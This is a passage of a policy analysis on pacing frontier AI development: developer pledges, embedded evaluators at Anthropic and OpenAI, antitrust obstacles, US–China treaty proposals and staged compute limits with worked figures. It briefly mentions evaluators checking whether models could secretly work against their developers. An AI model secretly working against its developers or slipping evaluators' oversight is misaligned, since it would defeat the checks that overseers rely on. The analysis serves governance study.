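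A low threshold may leave too much research outside the agreement. Under Dean and Larsen's 15 per cent cap on capabilities research, an outsider could match a covered firm's capabilities research with about a quarter of the firm's compute. Any outsider with more than about 7 per cent of the industry's compute could so do more of this research than A, and the parties would need a threshold of about 93 per cent to rule that out.

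This depends on whose compute is included in the total. If only American companies are included, a Chinese developer or a government laboratory can stay out of the agreement whatever the threshold. A firm that wants to stay out also benefits from understating its share, so an independent party has to count the chips.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a promise to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

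The change is defensible, since pausing alone is the worst outcome in the table and a promise that a company will break under pressure protects nobody. But if every company adopted the same rule and none had a significant lead, none would pause. Amodei says the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the lack of a significant lead could easily be the usual situation.

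A leading developer, presumably Anthropic, then made a conditional pledge. Lawfare quotes it as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software blog, describes Anthropic's June pledge as one "that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The criticism is fair if the condition covers every developer near the frontier, because a single holdout then releases the others. A pledge that took effect once it covered 90 per cent of frontier compute would be harder to escape.

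In his September essay, Amodei arranged his proposals by how many parties would have to act. A single company can admit embedded evaluators. These are outside specialists with roughly an employee's access, who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting them. Common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress require the frontier companies of the democratic countries to act together, and Amodei expects these measures to need government support. Coordination with authoritarian governments comes last, though he adds that the steps don't have to happen strictly in order.

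There is good reason to begin with the evaluators, because a promise to slow down if a rival does is worth little unless someone can see whether the rival has. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, and compares them to the supervisors bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. The same day, Altman promised to match the commitment.

Developers have also made commitments simultaneously. A group of leading companies accepted one set at the White House in July 2023, and sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, according to The National Law Review, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring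 in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But they set no qualifications for auditors and did not promise to publish the audits or to slow down. Six rivals signing together can probably agree only on what the least willing of them will accept.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for shared standards so that companies "who exercise greater caution" would not fall behind. OpenAI had already published its perplexity scores, despite their competitive sensitivity, as a step towards a common measure. Anthropic published its own curve within two weeks, which suggests that developers can match each other quickly when they give up little by doing so. Altman and Brockman also say that every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit to never building superintelligence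 in a way that surrenders human control, but they do not say how many would have to commit before the standards took effect. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

### How much the evaluators can see

Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the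 full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

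Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. The lowest includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in that tier need the company's approval to publish.

In November, METR used its access to publish an assessment of Anthropic's models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the assessment found the models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the findings led to calls for new regulation. This is some evidence that an evaluator chosen by a company can still publish results the company might have preferred to keep quiet.

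OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a month after Anthropic. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs.

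Critics say that this is less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR had proposed. Mother Jones is not a neutral observer, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its evidence here is a footnote that OpenAI wrote.

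The terms do protect unfavourable findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that OpenAI merely dislikes. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz considers the four groups good choices and the work valuable, but he concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the Accord, which asks for less than the September pledge, and does not mention the pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

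So OpenAI has matched Anthropic's announcement more closely than it has matched Anthropic's access for assessors. OpenAI's assessors are examining alignment and safeguards, and their published tasks do not include measuring how fast the company is improving its models. If Anthropic promised to slow down whenever OpenAI verifiably did, these assessments would not show whether OpenAI had slowed down.

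### Fourteen days and six weeks

Amodei's second essay proposes a law with five elements. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists them:

- risk assessments whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally
- compulsory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block release and internal training
- embedded evaluators
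- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help to improve the next one
- capability thresholds that stop training or deployment when safety has not kept up

According to Parekh, this law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Amodei wants the waiting period to last 60 to 90 days.

In Anthropic's own version, the company will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model immediately. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

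Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short. Like MIRI, he compares the race to driving through fog near a cliff, and the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude models lie between the start of self-improvement and the level of capability he fears. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, while the proposed law would add 360 to 540.

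Even those figures are too high, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. If a new model makes research r times as fast as the old one, a wait of T days costs

T × (1 − 1/r) days

With r = 2, the 14-day wait causes a delay of one week per generation, and the proposed law causes a delay of 30 to 45 days. Over six generations, the delays total six weeks under Anthropic's rule and six to nine months under the law. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, also considers Amodei's proposed waiting periods too short. He says that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

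The delay in training is larger. Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and The Straits Times reports that the company will wait longer if its safety and security work is not good enough by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. The company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and more than 100 others will follow. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

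Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. Anthropic also draws the line between capabilities research and safety research, on which the 14-day rule depends. Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. The disclosure is useful, but it only confirms a delay after the fact and would not detect a researcher using the new model on day ten.

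Anthropic wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long as the 14 days it has adopted itself. It may be starting with a small trial, or it may think 14 days is about as long as it can wait while its rivals don't wait at all. Both may be true, and the February change in its policy makes the second explanation quite plausible.

### Whom each step leaves out

| Commitment or proposal | Kind | Whom it covers | Whom it leaves out |
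|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Unilateral by Anthropic, partly matched by OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI | All other developers |
| The 14-day wait and the training delay | Unilateral | Anthropic | All other developers |
| The June pledge to slow down if others do | Conditional | Nobody, until the others slow down | Everyone for now |
| White House Accord | Simultaneous | Six American companies | Microsoft, smaller American laboratories, and European and Chinese developers |
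| Amodei's coordination among democracies | Simultaneous, proposed | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Chinese developers and companies behind the frontier |
| Amodei's law | Legal duty, proposed | Companies at or near the frontier within American jurisdiction | Smaller companies, and foreign ones outside that jurisdiction |
| Altman and Brockman's shared standards | Simultaneous, proposed | Every frontier laboratory that accepts them | Developers below the frontier, and any laboratory that refuses |

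The Accord's signatories only loosely match the companies at the frontier. Nvidia signed even though it mainly supplies chips to the others, while Microsoft, whose MAI-2 Base model predicts text about as well as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, did not. Leaving out a small laboratory does little harm in a document about internal controls. Omissions would matter more in a pledge to slow down, because Microsoft or a Chinese company such as DeepSeek could use the time to catch up.

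### Whether the companies need government first

The main legal obstacle to developers slowing down together is the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements in restraint of trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat an agreement as illegal without further inquiry if its only purpose is to restrict output, but if the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, they weigh its benefits to competition against its harms.

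A joint promise to develop models more slowly could look very much like a restriction of output, and the firm doubts that any safety justification would save an agreement that a court classified as one. It cites the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Court rejected that defence.

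The four kinds of commitment therefore carry different legal risks. A company can slow down on its own without any agreement. Matching a rival's public decision is usually lawful too, if each company decides for itself. A conditional offer is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies merely for inviting competitors to collude. A simultaneous pledge is clearly an agreement, and its legality depends on its content. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view companies much more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. The law therefore discourages the conditional and simultaneous pledges that companies would need if none wanted to slow down alone.

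European law raises a similar problem. According to Stijn Huijts of the law firm Geradin Partners, coordination that restricts innovation or disadvantages new entrants could violate the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. Huijts thinks careful discussions of common safety standards may still be possible if they do not keep competitors out of the market.

There are several ways around the antitrust obstacle. Amodei mentions government mediation and antitrust waivers in a footnote to his first essay, which Holland & Knight quotes. Congress could also write an exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already shields some joint research, but Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, looks for ways to let laboratories test models together, share information and pool resources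 without giving up the core principles of competition law.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways developers could pause after a model shows dangerous capabilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, have a single auditor test all their models and pause if any model fails, or pause because the law requires it. The proposal identifies antitrust law as a particular obstacle, which a legal requirement largely avoids because the companies would not be pausing by agreement with each other.

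David Sacks replied "go ahead" the day after Amodei's first essay. As Townhall (2026) reports, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they set the pace and can slow down without anyone's permission. He told them to stop pretending that they need to suspend antitrust law and form a cartel, or to have evaluators police competitors who are not at the frontier. He also thinks slowing down is in their own interest, because they could owe enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and because customers prefer reliable models. If they demanded their favourite regulations first, he would regard that as attempted regulatory capture.

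Much of this is right. No law stops a company from slowing down on its own, and since September both companies have done so for a few weeks without a waiver. Charlie Bullock, who wants stronger regulation than Sacks does, shares some of his suspicion. He points out in Common Dreams that Anthropic has so far supported only one federal bill, which contained none of the strong measures in Amodei's essay. If a company says it can't act until the government does, and then lobbies for a weak law, it has a good excuse for doing very little.

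Sacks's argument weakens when the two companies have to trust each other. He writes that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it", but such an agreement between two dominant competitors might break the law he says they need not suspend. He also notes their claim that recursive self-improvement is widening their lead. If so, they have less to fear from everyone else but more from each other, because the one that keeps racing could get permanently ahead, which is the situation where racing alone has a payoff of 5.

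Liability could reduce that payoff. If the expected damages from racing bring it below 4, the companies are playing an assurance game again, and promises are enough. Companies already face this threat, since California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and dozens of other incidents. However, no company can pay more than it owns, and the worst outcomes that Amodei and Altman describe would cost far more than that. Mowshowitz and Amodei both want to keep liability and add regulation to it.

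The US government also intervened in the companies' plans before either company asked for help with pacing. Fortune (2026) reported in July that officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The government can evidently restrain a release quickly when it wants to. But these restrictions applied to one company at a time, and delaying a model's release does not stop its developer from using it internally to build the next one.

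On the evidence so far, companies can take steps that delay them by days or weeks without the government, and they could take more of them. A slowdown of many months would need both legal permission to coordinate and some way to punish cheating. Even that might not be enough for Amodei, who calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer took part. If he would, the obstacle is a lack of assurance and enforcement, which a government could help to provide. Otherwise, even an antitrust waiver and a perfect inspection system would not get Anthropic to stop.

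## Whether developers, national law or an international agreement should come first

A government could let AI developers slow down together and punish those that cheat, but governments are also rivals. The United States may lose its lead if it limits its developers before China does, but if it waits for a treaty, its companies may build the systems it fears before negotiations finish. People who agree that there should be a limit therefore disagree about who should accept one first.

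### National law first

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project argued for starting with domestic action. It thinks the US government could make American companies pace their work almost immediately, though preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. It would begin with the crudest measure, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. To enforce the pause, the government could require companies to use all their computing power to run finished models for customers.

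The group sees the pause as a stopgap, after which training could resume under two minimums, for example 70 per cent of compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. Auditors would check that the company published all the code and results from the safety share, with few exceptions, so they would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would be giving its discoveries to competitors. The cap on using new models for research is an alternative to these minimums, and the limit on total risk would come last because it needs the most preparation. The group wants domestic pacing to become international as early as possible.

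In the meantime, it argues, American pacing would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil, and worse methods and models to steal. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that China depends so heavily on American work. Researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers, about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there, and most laboratories worldwide distil models.

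These figures suggest that China could make plenty of progress alone, but a count of papers is poor evidence of how much its companies now copy. American pacing could have some effect even if copying doesn't explain most of their progress. If a fifth of that progress came from copying, and that fifth slowed in step with the leaders, catching up would take 25 per cent longer. That delay would be useful, but much too small to make China's own decisions unimportant.

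Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a legal objection. One pointed out that no federal statute mentions training runs or shares of compute. The Supreme Court had also held, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the president's emergency economic powers do not authorise peacetime tariffs, so the commenter doubted that a court would let the president use those powers to cap AI research. The commenter expected new legislation and its rules to take four to six years, including the 12 to 24 months an agency typically needs to write rules after a law passes. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

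These are blog comments rather than legal opinions, but events in 2026 suggest that both readers are partly right. In June, the US government got Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks without any such statute, so a short, improvised pause seems possible. A system of audits and compute shares that lasts for years would be harder to sustain without one, because a company would eventually challenge it in court. Congress could shorten the wait by writing deadlines into the law, as the FRONTIER Act does by setting a 180-day deadline for several of its rules.

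A further comment makes a better argument for early legislation, which is that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could narrow it as soon as a finding threatened to delay training. Bank examiners don't have this problem because the law guarantees their access. The same problem arises between states, since the American government cannot credibly promise Chinese inspectors access to a data centre if it has no power to make the owner let them in. Countries therefore need some national law on access before a treaty can work, even if they don't need to legislate the limits themselves first.

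### An agreement between the United States and China first

A month before it proposed national pacing, the AI Futures Project published a plan with the opposite order. *AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, a scenario called "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains why the two countries might agree. The American government wants to slow down but fears that China would use the time to gain a dangerous advantage. China has similar fears about the technology, and it is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Since neither trusts the other, the agreement has to work even if both are trying to cheat. It therefore begins with the hardware:

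- The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
- They establish where all the existing chips are.
- They move the chips to data centres that the other side can audit.

The paper estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers keep sales records. The technology to monitor what the chips do would take one or two years to prepare.

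Under Plan A, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training models below a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, the two countries hold the ceiling at roughly the level of the most gifted humans and spend about ten years using these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Other states have little say over the rules, but get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth for joining.

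The authors set this pace partly because they expect agreements to decay. Astral Codex Ten mentions the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026. The hidden 1.5 per cent of chips is another reason to hurry, since the authors calculate that a secret project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

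The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no procedure for ordinary disagreements. If one country thinks the other is doing something unsafe, it can shut down the other's most valuable investments, and the other can then do the same. This is a serious gap. American officials accused Moscow for years of breaking the nuclear test ban based on poor seismic estimates, and an agreement that let them respond by disabling Soviet laboratories might not have survived the first accusation. The parties would need milder steps, such as questions, inspections and partial shutdowns.

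The scenario also assumes an unusually wise American government, and only the other countries have to behave as they plausibly would. It is therefore much better evidence that such an agreement could work than that the United States would propose one. The AI Futures Project seems to accept this, since its August post says that in reality it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

Scher and colleagues also start with the United States and China, but they want a halt instead of a rising ceiling. They describe their full treaty as an end goal, to be reached in gradual stages. The two countries' executive council could later admit states with significant power or special leverage over AI. The wider coalition would include as many countries as possible, offering members security and access to AI infrastructure and sanctioning countries that refuse to join.

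Inspections would also change over time. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips would later permit more kinds of work with fewer visits. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would cede the American lead, could leak secrets through inspections, and lacks the necessary political support. A government might think these drawbacks small if it accepted their estimate of the danger, but otherwise it would be very unlikely to give up its lead.

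### A treaty that pauses development only when tests go badly

Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons for preferring international rules to domestic ones. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so several countries must take part in checking compliance. The harm from a dangerous system would also cross borders, and competition between states could lead each to neglect safety.

The proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would initially require less of governments than a halt. Developers whose training runs exceed a compute threshold would accept audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits, and development could continue unless the institutes found the risks unacceptable and paused it. Models below the threshold would be exempt. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated could sign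 the treaty because it expects that a pause would never come.

The treaty's strictness then depends on what counts as a reason to stop. Scholefield and colleagues report that earlier writers disagree about this. Luca Righetti looks for tests whose bad results would persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a controlled trial of whether an AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to provide affirmative evidence that a model is safe.

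If tests were reliable, the two rules would produce similar decisions. But Britain's AI Security Institute has said that present evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so many results will be inconclusive. A developer with an inconclusive result would continue under Righetti's approach but stop under Miotti and Wasil's. Two governments could therefore sign the same treaty and expect opposite outcomes, unless the text specifies who must prove that a system is safe or unsafe.

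### A ban by statute

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment.

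MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that under the bill, individuals could face 20 years in prison and companies could face a "corporate death penalty" that would force them to dissolve. Casar says the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

This proposal also puts national law first, but less conditionally than the AI Futures Project's does, because the American ban would hold whether or not China adopted one. The United States would then use treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere, according to the sponsors' press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Sanders, like MIRI, compares the race to driving towards a cliff. If he is right, the United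 States has little reason to wait for China before stopping.

The bill exempts weaker systems through its definition of superintelligence. The press release defines superintelligence as an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The summary that MeriTalk describes has a broader definition, which includes a system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. This broader definition could cover some existing models, which arguably match people across a broad range of tasks already, and any strong open-weight model, which might be easy to modify. Courts would probably have to decide which systems are exempt.

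The Los Angeles Times gave the bill long odds in a Republican Congress, and even after the midterms Trump could veto it.

### Trump's position and China's response

Trump wants no general limits on AI. In September he told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in" (Common Dreams). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He called the technology the greatest transformation since the Industrial Revolution and almost completely good, but said it has some bad elements that need careful management.

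He holds this view mostly because he wants to keep the American lead and the growth he expects from it. His government has still restrained particular companies when a release alarmed it, so in practice it reserves the right to intervene case by case. Developers cannot plan around such interventions, and China gets nothing in return for them.

China is publicly more supportive of international rules. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In July, Xi had told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also offered developing nations help with AI and has proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries.

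None of these statements accepts a limit on training, and such a limit would be hard to reconcile with the enthusiasm for open models. If China agreed to a strict cap, countries that build on its published models would not get later versions. China might ask to exempt open models, but the United States would have good reason to refuse.

Talks between the US and China have dealt with easier matters. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, he also mentioned the understanding about human control of major military actions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement, but such guardrails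 do not appear in Bessent's or Xinhua's accounts as reported by Rediff.

The United States also tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who thinks both sides may prefer to build trust by starting with something easier, such as farm trade. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

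The dialogue could prepare for a limit even if neither government wants one yet. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. Exchanging test methods is a first step, because two governments that measure models differently cannot agree on a limit.

### Where the orders part

The proposals differ in whom they leave free at the beginning and in what happens if China refuses to take part.

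| Order | Who is free of the limits at first | What happens if China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's national pacing | All developers outside American jurisdiction | American companies slow down alone, and China slows only as far as it copies them |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Foreign developers | The American ban remains, with export controls and diplomacy against others |
| Plan A | All other states, until they join | The ceiling never begins |
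| Scher and colleagues' treaty | States outside the coalition, which face pressure to join | The halt never begins |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Developers below the threshold, and those above it until an institute orders a pause | The institutes can pause work only in the states that signed |
| Trump administration | Everyone, apart from occasional interventions | Nothing changes |

Much therefore depends on whether China would join. Plan A's reasoning is partly persuasive, since a country that is behind should welcome a tie. But the same reasoning implies that the leading country will be reluctant, and the American president currently objects more loudly than the Chinese president. China may also be more willing to praise cooperation while it expects the Americans to refuse.

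In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic proposes first securing a large lead for the democracies through tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. It says such a lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. A large lead would give the United States more time to be careful, but it would also make parity with China less attractive to Washington, and Beijing might reasonably suspect that any talks were meant to make the lead permanent. This order seems more likely to make the United States a cautious leader than to produce an agreement.

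*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose monitoring technology takes 18 months to prepare, the middle of Plan A's range, and the United States slows down alone until then. By the catch-up formula t = L / ((1 − k)(1 − s)), with L = 7 and t = 18, American developers would have to keep their speed s at 61 per cent of normal or more to stay ahead if China copied nothing (k = 0). If half of Chinese progress came from copying (k = 0.5), 22 per cent would be enough. If American developers stopped completely, their lead would last 7 months without copying and 14 with it. Moderate forms of national pacing could therefore plausibly hold until a treaty was ready to enforce, but a full pause probably could not.

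Verification is harder under a halt than under a rising ceiling. Suppose China owned chips equivalent to two million H100s (an invented figure) and inspectors found 98.5 per cent of them. The remaining 30,000, at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would perform about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second. They would exceed Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day but would need about two years and eight months to reach 10^27. Inspectors enforcing the lower limit would therefore have to find almost every chip. Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips because the legal models keep improving, and a secret project would have to overtake them with a small share of the hardware. But a rising ceiling also brings everyone closer to the dangerous level.

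Access to chips could also be an incentive for countries to join. A few companies in the United States, China and places closely tied to them design and make nearly all chips, so the two powers together could refuse to supply a state that stayed outside. This would put more pressure on a country that wants AI but cannot make the hardware than on China, which has its own designers and factories. The United States could offer China relief from its export controls, but if it wants the controls mainly to widen its lead, lifting them in exchange for an agreement that leaves the two countries level would defeat their purpose.

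These considerations favour starting with laws that appoint inspectors, set up chip registers and grant the power to impose a limit, since every later agreement would need them and they would reduce the lead only slightly. A strict national limit is riskier. It makes sense for someone who thinks the danger is near, as Sanders does, but much less sense for someone who mainly fears that China will win.

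### How a stage ends

An order of commitments also needs rules for moving from one stage to the next. Finke uses "relaxation condition" for a condition that allows a limit to be raised, and "termination condition" for one that ends the whole agreement. His survey of arms-control and environmental treaties found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole treaty. They mostly set rules for how a single state may leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

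Finke thinks a good condition would accurately track whether the danger has fallen, be easy to verify, leave states some control over their own policy and have worked in earlier treaties. He considers accuracy the most important, but it often conflicts with ease of verification. For example, anyone can check that two years have passed, but deciding whether researchers have learned to control advanced AI takes judgement, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would lobby over the answer.

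An expert council could make that judgement. For example, the parties might ask it whether the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years would be substantially lower with the agreement than without it. But governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious, and they would be reluctant to give the council so much power. They could instead ask it narrower questions, such as whether anyone had found a way to prove that an AI system meets stated safety requirements. The answers would be easier to verify, but solving such problems might not make AI safe.

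Finke recommends combining a fixed period with conditions set later. The parties would set up a new organisation when the agreement began, and at the end of the period it would specify when AI development could safely continue. States could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. This avoids having to write the conditions now, when the least is known. Developers could still prepare for the end of the period because its date would be fixed. The limit should stay in force if the organisation can't agree, so that nobody gains by obstructing its work.

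Finke proposes that signatories give four months' notice before withdrawing, in case a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories with a longer notice period might still have to keep to the limit when the outsider caught up. Four months is short compared with other treaties, since 72 per cent of the notice periods in a comparison of 86 agreements were longer or about the same. But a signatory with bad intentions could leave just as quickly, so inspectors would have to watch for unusual stockpiles of chips as well as forbidden training runs.

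### An example in three stages

The following example, with invented figures, shows why an exemption limit has to change as more parties join. Each stage lasts a year. While important developers remain outside the agreement, the limit must not fall below what the strongest of them could train in 90 days. Otherwise that developer could lawfully overtake the members.

In the first year, four American developers agree to a limit on training compute, with their government's permission. Their strongest rival is a Chinese company with 300,000 H100s, which could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. The four developers therefore set their limit at 10^27 FLOP and report any run of 10^26 FLOP or more. All other developers are exempt, whatever they train.

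In the second year, the United States and China impose the limit on all developers in their territory. The strongest developer still outside the limit has 20,000 chips and could reach about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the limit can fall to 10^26. The exemption also has to change, because a list of four restricted companies would leave out Chinese developers and government laboratories, and the new law covers thousands of small firms that nobody wants to inspect. The two states therefore exempt every training run below 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above it. Developers in other countries remain unrestricted.

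In the third year, all states join, so nobody can lawfully operate outside the agreement. The limit now depends on how dangerous models are and on what inspectors can find. The parties set it at 10^25 FLOP because a hidden cluster, which might have 1,000 chips, would need nearly ten months to perform that many operations. Runs below 10^23 FLOP stay exempt everywhere, but the agreement binds every country. A state without large clusters only has to report that it has none.

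| Stage | Members | Strict limit | Monitoring begins at | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four developers | 10^27 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | All other developers |
| 2 | The United States and China | 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Small runs in both countries, and all developers elsewhere |
| 3 | All states | 10^25 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | Small runs everywhere |

The limit falls tenfold at each step, but if methods improve threefold a year, part of each reduction only offsets that improvement. Using first-year methods, developers would need 10^27, 3 × 10^26 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP to match what the three limits allow.

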